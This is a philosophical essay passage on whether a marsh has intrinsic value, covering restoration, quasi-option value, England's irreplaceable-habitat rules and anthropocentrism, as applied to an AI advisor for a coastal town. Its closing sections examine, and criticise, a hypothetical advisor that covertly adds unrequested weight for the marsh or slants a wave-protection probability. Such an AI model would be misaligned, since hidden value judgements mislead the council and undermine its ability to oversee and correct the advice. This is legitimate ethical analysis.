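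The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974). He was more worried about policy analysis that makes plastic trees seem acceptable, by counting only the satisfaction of human wants, than about the boulevard itself. In such analysis, people who feel that they owe something to a forest must describe this obligation as one of their own interests, perhaps as enjoyment of the view. Tribe thought that people who do this for long enough may stop feeling the obligation. If he was right, an advisor that always translated concern for the marsh into benefits for residents might change what residents care about, and an advisor consulted by thousands of councils could do so on a large scale. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but Krieger's own claim that people learn their tastes in landscape makes it more plausible.

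Plastic trees also don't do some of the things real trees do, such as feed caterpillars and drop seeds. To find out whether function is all that matters, we have to imagine a copy that does everything the original did. An artificial marsh with moulded cordgrass and mechanical birds might break the waves and fool every visitor, but someone who accepts Taylor's biocentrism would object that it contains no organisms with a good of their own. The remaining test is to imagine a living copy, with the same species in the same places, on the site of a marsh that somebody has destroyed.

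### Faked nature

In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot considered mining companies that wanted to dig up coastal dunes and promised to rebuild them afterwards. Their promise relied on what he called the restoration thesis, the claim that recreating something of equal value fully makes up for destroying the original. He compared the rebuilt dunes to a forged painting. If a museum burned a Vermeer and hung a perfect copy, visitors who knew about it would feel that they had lost something, even if no expert could tell the two apart. The value of a painting depends partly on how it came to exist. Elliot thought the same was true of a wild place, because it is continuous with a past that people did not direct.

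Critics point out that a painting's origin matters because a painter achieved something, whereas dunes are not anyone's achievement. Elliot needs only the weaker claim that origins can affect value, and forgery is just one illustration of it. We also care whether a fossil is real, though no artist made it. These examples show that origin can matter to people who know about it, but not how much it matters compared with a cheaper wall or a safer street.

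In *The Big Lie* (1992), Eric Katz went further, arguing that people who restore a landscape make an artefact, a thing designed for human purposes, and that calling it nature conceals how much control they have taken. This fits a golf course planted with native grasses better than it fits the town's new marsh, where engineers would open gaps in the bank and the tide would then bring in silt and seeds that nobody had chosen. Suppose a storm had broken the bank on the next bay instead. A hundred years later, the two marshes might be very similar, yet Elliot and Katz would have to say that the storm's marsh has some value that the engineers' marsh lacks. Perhaps it does, but few people would pay much to swap one for the other, so origin probably matters little when natural processes have mostly shaped the marsh.

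Whether a marsh's origin matters also depends on where intrinsic value lies. If it lies in individual organisms, as Taylor thought, a restored marsh with as many crabs as the old one contains as much value, because a crab can do well or badly in either. Creating the restored marsh still doesn't undo the deaths of the crabs in the old one. If the value lies partly in the natural processes that produce life, as Rolston thought, interrupting those processes could be a separate loss.

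Andrew Light's reply to Elliot and Katz, in *Ecological Restoration and the Culture of Nature* (2000), is the most helpful for the town. He distinguished malevolent restorations, which people offer as an excuse for new damage, from benevolent ones, which repair damage already done. Elliot's argument is strong against the first kind. Benevolent restoration is more like cleaning a painting that earlier owners had covered with varnish than like forging one. Light added that people who restore a place often come to care about it more, which is hard to describe as domination.

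Whether the town's restored marsh passes Elliot's test depends on what, if anything, the council is offering it in exchange for, so an advisor can't settle the question by inspecting the marsh alone. If the council opens the bank to repair an estuary that lost its marshes to farming, it isn't offering the new marsh to replace something it is about to destroy, and Elliot's argument gives no reason against the scheme. If the council instead runs the wall across the old marsh and offers the same new marsh as full compensation, the new marsh fails the test. It may contain the same plants, but it can't give back a place that has been marsh for a thousand years.

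### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more general reason to resist such exchanges in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that when something intrinsically valuable exists, we have reason to keep that very thing, not just to preserve the total amount of value in the world. Suppose the old marsh scored 10 and the council could bury it and create one scoring 11. Under the scoring formula, the council should make the exchange, because the gain is larger than the loss. Cohen thought that someone who accepted every such exchange would be treating valuable things as mere containers for value.

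Cohen accepted that other reasons can outweigh the reason to keep a valuable thing. He could accept burying the marsh if the replacement scored 100, or if the wall would save lives. He also distinguished the value of a particular thing from the special value it has for someone with a personal connection to it. His example of the second was an eraser he had used throughout his career and wouldn't swap for a better one. Residents whose grandparents cut hay on the marsh may value it in both ways.

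Cohen's view explains what people often mean when they call a marsh irreplaceable even though they know ecologists can create others. But it applies only to things that already have intrinsic value, so nobody can use it to show that the marsh has any. Someone who thinks only feelings matter can accept that a parent shouldn't trade one child for a slightly happier one, and still see no reason to keep this marsh rather than replace it with a better one.

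### What the town might still learn

Destroying the marsh might also be a mistake because nobody yet knows what it is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) brought this problem into the economics of nature conservation, where earlier studies had often treated uncertain damage as if its size were known. The paper considers land whose development cannot be undone. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it after finding that it has little value, but a planner who has already developed it cannot recover what was lost after finding that it was precious. The prospect of learning more therefore gives preservation an advantage that a simple comparison of average outcomes misses. Economists call this advantage quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

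A small example shows how large the advantage can be. We can divide the future into two periods, for example the next ten years and everything after, and measure benefits in millions of pounds. If the town builds the wall across the old marsh now, it gains 10 in the first period and 8 in the second. If it keeps the marsh and patches the old bank, it gains 4 in the first period. There is then a 0.3 chance that the marsh will prove worth 30, perhaps because it breaks storm waves far better than expected, and a 0.7 chance that it will prove worth nothing. In the second period the town can still build the wall across the marsh and gain 8.

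| Plan | First period | Second period (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall across the marsh now | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Keep the marsh, then choose without having learned anything | 4 | 9, from keeping the marsh | 13 |
| Keep the marsh, learn what it is worth, then choose | 4 | 14.6 | 18.6 |

Without learning, the best the town can do after preserving the marsh is to go on preserving it, because an average of 0.3 × 30 = 9 beats the 8 it would gain from building. With learning, it keeps the marsh only if the marsh turns out to be valuable, and otherwise builds the wall:

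$$4 + (0.3 \times 30) + (0.7 \times 8) = 18.6$$

The quasi-option value is 5.6, the difference between 18.6 and 13. It reverses the choice, since 13 is less than 18 and 18.6 is more. The chance that the marsh is valuable has to be above 47% to justify preserving it if the town will learn nothing, but only above 27% if the town will learn whether it is valuable.

However, the town is only 0.6 million better off than if no information were coming, because it would then have built the wall and gained 18 million. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value is in general different from the value of information in the decision as a whole. It also found that some of the results need modifying when people can choose how much land to develop, rather than all or none of it. An advisor should therefore not tell the council that waiting makes the town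 5.6 million better off. It should also not add a bonus for irreversibility to the 18.6 million, because that would count the same advantage twice.

The result depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the original 1974 argument assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is reasonable if scientists are already measuring how similar marshes elsewhere cope with storms, but not if the town can learn something only by building. For example, the town may not be able to find out how quickly plants will colonise the low fields until it lets the tide in. In that case, the prospect of learning favours opening a small gap in the bank as a trial.

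Northen and Wang claim that biological systems are poorly understood and irreplaceable. They suppose that the more anyone learns about biology, the more complexity and future usefulness they find, and they expect this to hold for language models as well as for people. They worry that a model that treats living systems as "fully simulable" would be less likely to preserve them. In the example, such a model would treat the marsh's value as already known, so it would have no reason to wait.

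Northen and Wang's worry is reasonable, but it supports less protection than the word "irreplaceable" suggests. Not understanding a system gives us a reason to wait only if we can expect to learn something that would change the decision. If another decade of study is unlikely to raise anyone's estimate of the marsh's value, then the quasi-option value, the value of waiting to learn more, is close to zero, however little we understand the marsh. Their benchmark doesn't test this kind of reasoning either, since a model could give marshes a high chance of success while ignoring that one choice closes off another. They list a preference for reversible over irreversible actions as a separate disposition to measure later, and that disposition is more relevant to this argument.

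An advisor can account for quasi-option value without taking a view on intrinsic value. Leaving it out of a comparison is an analytical mistake, like forgetting that a wall needs repairs. The only complication is that the town might also learn something about ethics, and residents in ten years might be convinced that ecosystems matter for their own sake and regret having buried one. But philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1970s, so an answer within ten years seems unlikely.

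### How England separates irreplaceable habitat from the sum

England's planning system is one example of taking irreplaceability seriously in practice. Since 2024, most developers there have had to leave a site's biodiversity at least 10% higher than they found it, a rule called biodiversity net gain (BNG). They calculate the gain with an official metric that converts different habitats into units, so that new or improved habitat can offset lost habitat. Mondaq's *Reducing The BNG Burden For Smaller Developers* (2026) describes an exemption from the rule, starting in August 2026, for sites under 0.2 hectares, unless the work harms habitat on the site that the government has made a conservation priority.

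Irreplaceable habitat is an exception to this trading. The official guidance, *How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain*, defines it as habitat that nobody can create, or that would take a very long time to recover its normal ecological function, perhaps because of its age, uniqueness, species diversity or rarity. A developer must record all such habitat on the site, but the official calculator automatically leaves any harm to it out of the baseline. The developer must minimise the harm and agree a case-specific compensation plan with the planning authority. None of this compensation counts toward the 10%, which the developer must still achieve on the rest of the site. The developer also cannot compensate for the harm by buying credits from the government.

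The guidance allows planners to permit the loss of irreplaceable habitat in exceptional circumstances, and the UK Government's *Biodiversity Gain Requirements (Irreplaceable Habitat) Regulations 2024* require the compensation to be appropriate to the type of habitat lost. National policy has since become firmer. CIEEM's *Revised National Planning Policy Framework published* (2026), a summary by the professional body for ecologists, reports that under the August 2026 framework, proposals causing the loss or deterioration of irreplaceable habitats "should be refused". The government still hasn't given this policy a fixed weight. MHCLG's *Government response to the proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2026) explains that the housing ministry rejected a ranked set of terms for the priority of different issues and left decision-makers to weigh them in each case.

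So the English system takes irreplaceable habitat out of the sum and applies a separate test, instead of giving it a very large *w*. Even with a very large *w*, enough new grassland could eventually outweigh an ancient wood. An advisor working for an English town should follow the same procedure because it is the law, whatever the advisor or its developer thinks about the value of marshes.

Deciding which habitats belong on the list has been harder. Defra's *Irreplaceable habitats and BNG* (2023) called the first list initial and promised a consultation on a final one the following year. In March 2026, The Rivers Trust (2026) was still asking for the full list and urging the government to add chalk streams because England has 85% of the world's. Its submission also says that 83% of England's chalk stream water bodies fail to reach good ecological status. CIEEM reports that the framework the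 government published that August left out chalk streams, though its definition includes salt marsh.

The town's old marsh raises a similar difficulty. For net gain, the 2024 Regulations list only two kinds of salt marsh as irreplaceable, and one of them is the cordgrass sward. The UK Government describes these swards as colonising anything from very soft mud to shingle. The cordgrass now common in them is a hybrid that arose on England's south coast in the nineteenth century, and people planted it widely to hold mud in place. If a habitat is called irreplaceable because nobody can create it, it is strange to include one whose main plant spreads so readily. There may be good reasons to protect an old sward, such as the deep layers of silt beneath it or the animals that have settled there. But an advisor needs to know which of these reasons applies in order to say what compensation could achieve,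 and can't learn that from the list.

### If everything is unique

A critic might object that uniqueness does not set living systems apart. The town's car park also has a history that no other car park will share. If uniqueness were enough to rule out destroying something, the council could never demolish anything.

Uniqueness matters only when what makes a thing unique also helps make it valuable. On Cohen's view, the council has no special reason to keep a car park that nobody values for its own sake, however unusual its cracks are. The objection is weak against the other two senses of "irreplaceable," because most things can be replaced in those senses. Cars can park on many other surfaces, and few people expect to learn anything from studying this one. Still, the objection succeeds against careless uses of the word. An advisor that calls the marsh irreplaceable should state what would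 be lost and why a substitute wouldn't supply it, because otherwise the word adds emphasis without giving a reason.

### When waiting does its own damage

Advice to wait can sound cautious even when waiting is dangerous. The council wants a sea defence because storms already threaten the town, and a resident's death is as irreversible as the loss of the marsh. The example above assumed that the patched bank would keep the town safe for the first ten years. Suppose instead that waiting carries a 5% chance of a flood costing 20 million pounds, which building the wall now would remove. The expected cost of that risk is 1 million pounds, which reduces the value of waiting from 18.6 million to 17.6 million. Building now, at 18 million, is then the better choice again.

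Money can also be hard to recover. The OECD notes that investment costs can be irreversible when equipment has only one use, as with fishing fleets. The town couldn't sell a seawall it turned out not to need. Sunk costs also matter in the theory of business investment, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how that theory relates to the one Fisher and Arrow developed for wild land. Even a council that didn't care about marshes might therefore want to wait before spending heavily on concrete. It might also hesitate to open the bank, because salt water could ruin the soil in the fields for years. An advisor has to list what each option, including doing nothing, would make permanent, instead of assuming that only construction is final.

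### Old marshes and new ones

Even if the old marsh is irreplaceable in every sense, that gives the council a reason not to bury it but no reason to create a marsh somewhere else. The council could fully respect the old marsh by moving the wall a hundred metres inland and building no new marsh.

The new marsh doesn't exist yet, so it has no history and there is nothing to preserve. On Cohen's view, there may be more reason to preserve the fields behind the bank, especially if they are old hay meadows that people have looked after for generations. Letting in the sea would destroy them, and this would be a loss even if the new marsh were somewhat more valuable. An advisor that automatically recommended the biological solution because living systems are irreplaceable could help destroy an existing one.

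The argument supports the new marsh only indirectly, by giving the council a reason to keep the land available for it. Even if the council builds the wall now, a later council can turn the low fields into marsh by letting in the tide, but it would first have to remove any houses built there. Someone who is unsure how well marshes protect towns could reasonably recommend building the wall now, on a line that spares the old marsh, and banning construction in the fields.

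## The case that only people or sentient beings count

The council can count much of what the town would lose by burying its old marsh without assuming that marshes have intrinsic value. Some philosophers think the comparison is complete once an advisor has counted the effects on people, or on people and other sentient creatures. If they are right, the correct extra weight *w* is zero for both the cordgrass and the marsh as a whole.

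### What can matter to a plant

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, asked what kinds of things can have rights. The caretakers of the Taj Mahal have a duty to look after it, but for the sake of visitors and the nation. The building has no "sake" of its own, because nothing can go well or badly for it. Feinberg concluded that only beings with interests can have rights, since nobody can benefit a thing without interests or act on its behalf.

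He then argued that plants have no interests. Interests come from desires and aims, and a creature that desires something must have at least a rudimentary belief about it. A gull that drops a mussel on a rock seems to believe that the shell will break. A tree has no beliefs, so it has no desires or interests.

Feinberg distinguished two senses of the word "need". A thing can need whatever it must have to perform some function, as a car needs oil, or a creature can need whatever it would be worse off without, as a hungry child needs a meal. He thought trees need water only in the first sense, so a tree without water is no more harmed than a car without oil. Even when we say that plants are flourishing, we are often describing our own interests. Gardeners pinch off dead flowers to stop a bush setting seed, and say that the bush is flourishing when it responds with more flowers.

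This argument has a gap. Feinberg explained that mere things have no interests because they lack, among other things, conscious wishes and a "direction of growth". But plants have a direction of growth. He excluded them only by also requiring beliefs, which might also exclude a crab that can feel pain but believes nothing.

Peter Singer's *The Environment*, a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*, avoids this problem by requiring only the capacity to feel. Singer imagines a state that wants to dam a wild river, which would give a thousand people three years' work and drown a valley of ancient pines. We can ask what it is like to be a possum drowning there, even if we can only answer that it must be horrible, but there is nothing it is like to be a pine with flooded roots. Singer thinks that biocentrists such as Taylor describe plants metaphorically as "pursuing" their own good and then argue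 as if this were literally true, when one could equally say that a river strives to reach the sea.

Singer also sees no way to compare the flourishing of different plants without referring to feelings. Most people would save a two-thousand-year-old pine before a tussock of grass, but probably because the pine is old, huge and beautiful. An advisor on the shore project could make a poor estimate of how much a starving bird suffers, but it wouldn't know what to estimate for the cordgrass. This is a serious practical problem, though the cordgrass may still have a value that is hard to measure.

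Biocentrists reply that critics confuse being interested in something, which takes a mind, with having an interest in it, which may not. John Basl and Ronald Sandler draw this distinction in *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013). Vitamin C would have helped a sailor with scurvy in 1700, even though he had never heard of it and didn't want any, so a thing can be good for a creature that doesn't want it. But the sailor felt pain from his sore gums, so the example doesn't show that a thing can be good for something that never wants or feels anything.

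One difficulty for this view is that if the last man fells a tree that no animal uses, Singer has to say that the man has harmed nothing. *Respect for life*, an essay critical of Singer, objects that most of the biological world, including microbes, plants and ecosystems, still has "to be taken into account". This fairly describes what Singer leaves out, but he would ask what there is to take into account in a microbe's life, and biocentrists need to answer that question.

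### The objection from artefacts

Their best answer is that the good of a plant is a biological fact and not a metaphor. To show this, they have to explain why acid rain is bad for a maple without mentioning anyone's fondness for maples or any wish of the tree's. Basl and Sandler think natural selection provides the explanation. Flowers produce nectar today because nectar attracted pollinators to their ancestors, so attracting pollinators is what nectar is for. By the same reasoning a heart is for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, since hearts would exist without the noise but not without the pumping. The argument has four steps:

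1. The parts and processes of a plant exist because of what they did for its ancestors.
2. Anything whose parts were selected for their effects in this way is directed toward ends.
3. Anything directed toward ends has a good of its own, which consists of whatever helps it to reach them.
4. So plants have a good of their own.

The problem is that the same argument applies to a wheelbarrow. Its designer gave it two handles because of what they do, so its parts were also selected for their effects. By the same reasoning, it is directed toward an end and therefore has a good of its own. Elliott Sober had raised a similar objection in *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986). If something can have needs without having a mind, it is hard to explain why plants have needs but machines don't.

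Basl and Sandler accept the odd conclusion. They suggest that even after humans had died out, being left to soak would be bad for our iron pans and rusting would be bad for our cars. But they leave open whether anyone should care. According to Dunnington's review, Basl's later book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), presents biocentrists with a dilemma. If they reject the selection-based account, they have no good explanation of how a plant can have a welfare. If they accept it, corkscrews have a welfare too, and then either corkscrews have moral standing or having a welfare isn't enough for moral standing. Basl thinks it isn't enough, and that neither plants nor corkscrews have moral standing.

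Basl's argument is stronger than Feinberg's or Singer's because it grants the claim biocentrists have worked hardest to establish, that things can be bad for organisms that aren't sentient. Basl agrees that weedkiller is literally bad for weeds but denies that this gives us a moral reason to spare them.

The objection that artefacts also have ends bears directly on the choice between a biological and a synthetic solution, because the synthetic one consists of artefacts. Suppose the seawall has a tide gate that closes when a float rises. Engineers chose every part of the gate for what it does, and silt in the hinge is bad for it in the same sense that salt water is bad for clover. The old earth bank also has an end, which opening gaps in it would defeat. If being directed toward ends gives a thing some weight, the advisor has to give weight to the gate and the bank as well as the cordgrass,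 and it loses its reason for favouring the marsh. A biocentrist could reply that the marsh contains far more plants than the wall contains gates, but then someone would have to decide whether each part of a gate also counts separately.

Most people will say that the gate obviously doesn't matter. If they're right, having ends can't be what makes the cordgrass matter, and the biocentrist has to find something else that the cordgrass has and the gate lacks.

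The selection-based account offers even less reason to give weight to the marsh as a whole. According to Dunnington, Basl argues that natural selection sometimes acts on groups of organisms, but rarely on whole species and never on ecosystems. Selection gave cordgrass its tolerance of salt, but it didn't shape marshes to hold back waves, so on this account the marsh has no ends and therefore no good of its own.

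### What organisms have that machines lack

The obvious difference is that cordgrass is alive. Basl and Sandler object that pointing this out only repeats the claim in dispute unless someone explains why being alive matters.

A more promising reply is that living things maintain themselves. A cordgrass plant builds its own leaves, and the leaves make the sugar that keeps the rest of the plant growing, whereas the tide gate depends on a mechanic. Basl and Sandler answer that some machines partly maintain themselves too. A computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and quarantines viruses. But the computer didn't build the fan and can't grow another, so the difference seems real. Some philosophers have based a rival account on it, in which a part's purpose depends on how it now helps to keep the whole going, whatever its history. Basl defended the selection-based account against this rival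 in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*.

The rival account does separate the cordgrass from the gate, as the town's advisor would need. However, a candle flame also maintains itself, by melting the wax that feeds it, and few people think we wrong a flame by blowing it out. Biocentrists could require a more complex kind of self-maintenance. Even then, they would have described what is special about organisms without showing why it creates a moral claim on us. A future machine that could repair and rebuild itself might also meet their requirement.

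Others appeal to natural origin. In *Synthetic Biology* (2008), Preston notes that Leopold and Rolston gave moral weight to the naturalness of wild nature. He argues that people who share this view should object to organisms that engineers build from scratch, because these are not part of the long history of descent with modification. That history would also distinguish cordgrass from tide gates, but it seems irrelevant to whether something has a good of its own. Basl and Sandler imagine a laboratory organism with only the genes it needs to survive and reproduce. Taking away its food is bad for it, whoever designed it. Dunnington also reports an objection from Basl's book that if being designed ruled out having ends, plants would have none if God had designed them.

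Natural origin may still be a reason to value a place, as Elliot argued about dunes. On that view, the old marsh would deserve weight because of its history, and a bed of cordgrass altered in a laboratory would deserve little or none.

Finally, a biocentrist could say that the gate's ends are ours, since we made it for our use. But people also bred sheepdogs for use, and a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as for the shepherd. Likewise, alkaline soil seems bad for cultivated blueberry bushes as well as for their growers. Basl and Sandler conclude that why something came to have its ends doesn't determine whose ends they are.

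Even if cordgrass differs from a gate, none of these replies shows that it has a claim on us. But the objection affects only people who base the value of living things on their having ends or a welfare. It doesn't affect Callicott, who traces all value to valuers. His position, however, gives the advisor less reason to treat living systems differently from structures, because people can also value a lighthouse or an old seawall for its own sake.

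### Human interests after reflection

Someone could accept that plants have no claim on us and still think most planning treats nature badly. The American philosopher Bryan Norton took this position in *Environmental Ethics and Weak Anthropocentrism* (1984). Anthropocentrism is the view that only human interests matter in themselves. Norton called it "strong" when it counts only felt preferences, the wants people happen to have now. His own "weak" version also counts considered preferences, the ones people would have after careful thought, including thought about whether those preferences fit a worldview they have good reason to hold.

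We can consider a felt preference mistaken without appealing to nature's intrinsic value. A resident may want a go-kart track on the low fields, then change her mind after canoeing through a marsh elsewhere. Norton said that nature has transformative value when experiencing it changes people's preferences in this way. Minteer explains in *Unity among Environmentalists* that Norton's view also included an obligation to leave future generations enough resources.

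For an advisor, this means that a survey of what residents want today is only a starting point. But someone has to decide which experiences improve people's preferences. A morning in a canoe might persuade the resident to favor the marsh, while an evening with a family whose house flooded might persuade her to favor the wall. Norton's theory needs a reason to trust the first change of mind that doesn't assume the marsh is the better choice. An advisor that arranged only the canoe trips would be steering the council toward the marsh.

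In *Reply to Norton*, McShane argued that her objections to anthropocentrism apply to the weak version as well as the strong one. Her main worry, from an earlier paper, was that ethics also concerns how we should feel, and that it is hard to love or revere a place while believing it matters only for what it does for us. That may be right about the residents, but it has less force against an advisor, whose job of comparing schemes doesn't require loving the place.

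### Do the two ethics recommend the same policies?

In *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), Norton argued that the dispute matters much less in practice than philosophers had supposed. According to his convergence hypothesis, someone who consistently takes account of the full range of human values over time will support the same environmental policies as someone who consistently believes that nature has intrinsic value, because human interests and the good of nature both depend on the long-term health of ecological systems. People can't have fish, clean water and beautiful coasts for centuries unless the natural processes behind them continue, and those processes also sustain wildlife.

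This claim, like Sterba's similar one about general principles, implies that a separate weight for living systems would add little. An advisor that used one might also double-count by adding a bonus for the marsh to an estimate that already includes everything the marsh does for people in the next century.

Minteer reports that Norton called convergence an article of faith for environmentalists, but also an empirical claim that evidence could refute. Norton drew on environmental decisions and on interviews with campaign leaders and policymakers. American law also gives him some support. The federal rules protecting wetlands, among the most admired parts of US environmental law, are based on human concerns such as flooding, recreation and water supply. Human-centred reasons can therefore produce strong protection, although people who believe in intrinsic value might still want stronger rules.

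Minteer and Robert Manning tried to test the hypothesis more directly in *Convergence in Environmental Values* (2000), using a survey of Vermont residents about their environmental ethics and their views on managing national forests. They concluded that the results supported a general version of the hypothesis. But a survey of attitudes shows only whether people with different values currently favour similar policies. Norton's claim is about which policies those values would support if people applied them consistently over a long time, which is much harder to observe. Rolston notes that Norton promotes convergence as well as predicting it, so some of the agreement between environmentalists could result from persuasion or the need for allies.

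One of Norton's examples shows how limited the agreement can be. Two people oppose a strip mine in a wilderness, one because she thinks the place is sacred and the other because he likes hiking there. Once they have stopped the mine, he supports a bigger car park for visitors and she opposes it. A proposal for a boardwalk through the nesting area could divide supporters of the town's marsh in the same way.

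The two ethics differ more seriously over species that nobody uses. The encyclopedia article *Environmental Ethics* cites the biologist David Ehrenfeld's example of the Houston toad, which urban sprawl had endangered and which has no known or conjectured value as a resource. Ehrenfeld added that thousands of threatened species are like it. Norton responded by broadening the idea of human well-being to include more than resources.

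Another answer is that the toad might turn out to be useful. Sober called this an argument from ignorance, because if we know nothing about a species' uses, we have no evidence that it has any. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, replied that we should treat such arguments as arguments from probability. Attfield seems right, since some obscure species have proved valuable. But the probabilities may be too small to justify the protection environmentalists want. If a toad has one chance in 10,000 of yielding a drug worth £100 million, its expected value as a source of drugs is £10,000, which wouldn't pay for moving a road.

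Poor countries are another hard case. Katz and Oechsli (1993), in *Moving beyond Anthropocentrism*, argued that human interests alone can't resolve disputes over development in the Amazon, where the people who would gain from clearing forest may badly need the income. Westra (1997), in *Why Norton’s Approach is Insufficient for Environmental Ethics*, similarly claimed that weak anthropocentrism can't resolve some difficult cases. Minteer mentions campaigners who want to release elephants, cheetahs and lions in North America to stand in for large animals that died out there thousands of years ago. The campaigners say they want to restore wild nature for its own sake, and it is doubtful that human interests, taken as a whole, would justify the releases.

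Norton's defenders can always reply that the critics have left out some human value, such as wonder, or the wish to live in a world that still has toads. But the more they rely on this reply, the less the hypothesis predicts. If "human values" include the conviction that a toad matters for its own sake, the two sides agree because one has adopted the other's premise. It seems reasonable to expect convergence for large, productive ecosystems such as estuaries, but it is much less likely for a single obscure species.

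### What still counts on the shore

Someone who gives living systems no separate weight can still give weight to the animals on the shore. Singer thinks that equal suffering deserves equal weight whatever the species, so the birds that feed on the mudflat count directly. Moving elsewhere may not save them, because any place that could feed them probably already has as many birds as it can support. In his dam example, most of the displaced animals drown or starve. The same applies to the voles and nesting skylarks in the low fields if the council lets in the tide. Singer gives some weight to the death of an animal that can't plan ahead, but less than to the death of a person.

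The young fish that would grow up in the new marsh are harder to assess. Singer says that, on one version of utilitarianism, destroying a habitat also counts as the loss of all the animals that would have lived there later, so creating a habitat might count as a gain. But he admits that we don't know whether wild animals' lives contain more pleasure than pain, and most young fish die within weeks. We also don't know whether worms and crabs feel anything. Someone who believes that only sentient beings count still has to decide how to act under that uncertainty.

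Future people count on both views. Feinberg thought we have duties to protect threatened species, but that we owe these duties to future human beings and not to the species. Singer warns about the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year it lies in the future. At 3% a year, a benefit worth £1 million in a century counts as only about £52,000 today. He thinks discounting gives the wrong result for ancient wild places because later generations can't buy them back with the money we earn by destroying them.

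The advisor should also count walks, birdwatching and the beauty of the place. Singer compares the beauty of wilderness with that of the paintings in the Louvre, which few people would destroy for any economic gain. Sober also looks to aesthetic value to support environmentalism within traditional ethics. The advisor should count the residents' concern for the marsh as well, which existence value measures.

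With all this included, Singer concludes that the case for preserving the remaining significant areas of wilderness is far stronger than the economic case for destroying them, at least where nobody needs to destroy them for food or shelter. An AI advisor that followed him could therefore recommend much more environmental protection than is now usual, while giving plants and ecosystems no weight of their own.

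The two sides would still disagree if a botanist found a drab seaweed on the line of the wall that grows nowhere else on Earth. No animal eats it, and few residents care about it even after hearing what it is. Moving the wall to save it would cost £300,000. The chance of a future use, the interest of a few scientists and the mild regret of everyone else might together be worth £50,000, in which case Singer's and Norton's views both imply that the town should build where it planned. Many people will feel that this leaves out the extinction itself. The critics answer that an extinction is bad only if it is bad for someone, and that a seaweed doesn't count as someone.

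## Whether an advisor may add weight the user did not ask for

Even if the critics are wrong, and the worms, the marsh and even the drab seaweed have intrinsic value, that alone doesn't entitle an AI advisor to count that value when nobody has asked it to. Similarly, an accountant might be right that her client should give more to charity, but she isn't allowed to fill in his tax return as if he had.

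Suppose the council's engineer asks the advisor to compare the wall and the marsh on cost, safety and upkeep, and to say which is better. On those criteria the wall scores 72 out of 100 and the marsh 68. The advisor adds 6 points to the marsh's score for the living things it would support, minus those it would destroy, and says the marsh is better. The council didn't ask for those points and won't know about them unless the advisor mentions them. "Paternalism" is usually the wrong word for this, though people who object to it often use that word.

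### Whose good the extra points serve

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defined paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the riders. Dworkin later included interference with autonomy, and added the condition that the person has not consented.

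The advisor isn't being paternalistic when it adds extra points without the council's consent, because it adds them for the sake of the marsh, not for the council's good. It might add them even if it expected the town to be worse off. Similarly, a law against poisoning a neighbour's dog restricts the poisoner without being paternalistic toward him, because it protects the dog. Advice also probably doesn't interfere with anyone, since the council can ignore it. A hidden weight comes closer to interference, because councillors who don't know about it can't decide for their own reasons.

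The advisor is being paternalistic if it adds the points because it expects residents to be happier living beside a marsh, when the council has said that it wants to judge this for itself. Norton's idea that nature can improve people's preferences makes this tempting, since a resident who wants a go-kart track may one day be glad she didn't get it. The advisor can still tell the council that residents might enjoy walking by the marsh, which isn't paternalistic because the council can decide what to do with the information.

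Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support "human and ecological flourishing" as well as avoid harm. They warn that such systems could become paternalistic if they contain hidden beliefs about what is good, push users toward a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They contrast "technocratic imposition" with "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them pursue their own goals. Their warning suits human flourishing better than ecological flourishing, because paternalism means steering people for their own good. An advisor that secretly steered the council to protect residents' health would be paternalistic, while one that did so for the sake of the cordgrass would not be, though it might be wrong for another reason.

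### Better complaints than paternalism

One possible complaint is that giving weight to the marsh is moralistic. Philosophers use "legal moralism" for the view that the state may forbid conduct because it is immoral, even if it harms no one. Whether the weight is moralistic in this sense depends on who can be a victim. Taylor would say that burying lugworms harms creatures whose good counts. Singer would say that a weight for cordgrass enforces a moral rule that protects no one. The complaint will therefore persuade only people who already agree with Singer.

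In everyday use, moralism means lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice. An engineer who asks about concrete mixes and gets four paragraphs about lugworms has reason to be annoyed, even if they are accurate. It would be worse for the advisor to avoid annoying her by adding the 6 points without telling her.

It would be worse because the engineer will read "the marsh is the better scheme" as a verdict on cost, safety and upkeep, the criteria she gave. She will be misled and unable to correct for it. If the council has already agreed to create new mudflat further up the coast, for example, the 6 points may count a loss that the new mudflat will make up for, but she can't remove them if she doesn't know about them. The influence is even harder to detect if the advisor adds no points and instead picks the most optimistic estimate of how well marshes stop waves. It would then be misstating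 a probability, *p*, to express a view about value, *w*, and people could drown as a result.

Declaring the weight openly avoids this problem but doesn't settle who is entitled to set it. The council answers to voters. A planning officer can't add a charge for protecting wildlife to residents' tax bills, even if the officer is right that they should pay more for it. An AI advisor has less power than the officer because it only makes recommendations, but its lack of authority matters most when a busy council adopts its ranking without examining how it was reached.

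Assuming that the marsh has intrinsic value also makes the advisor's task look easier than it is. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, suggested that an AI system designed around people's interests or needs might overlook the intrinsic value of the environment. But he pointed out that developers can align a system only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. The 6 points would come from a developer's instructions or the model's training. If the right number were 2 or 60, inspecting the marsh wouldn't reveal the mistake. Gabriel thought it might be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, which here would mean finding out what the town thinks.

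### Reasons for restraint

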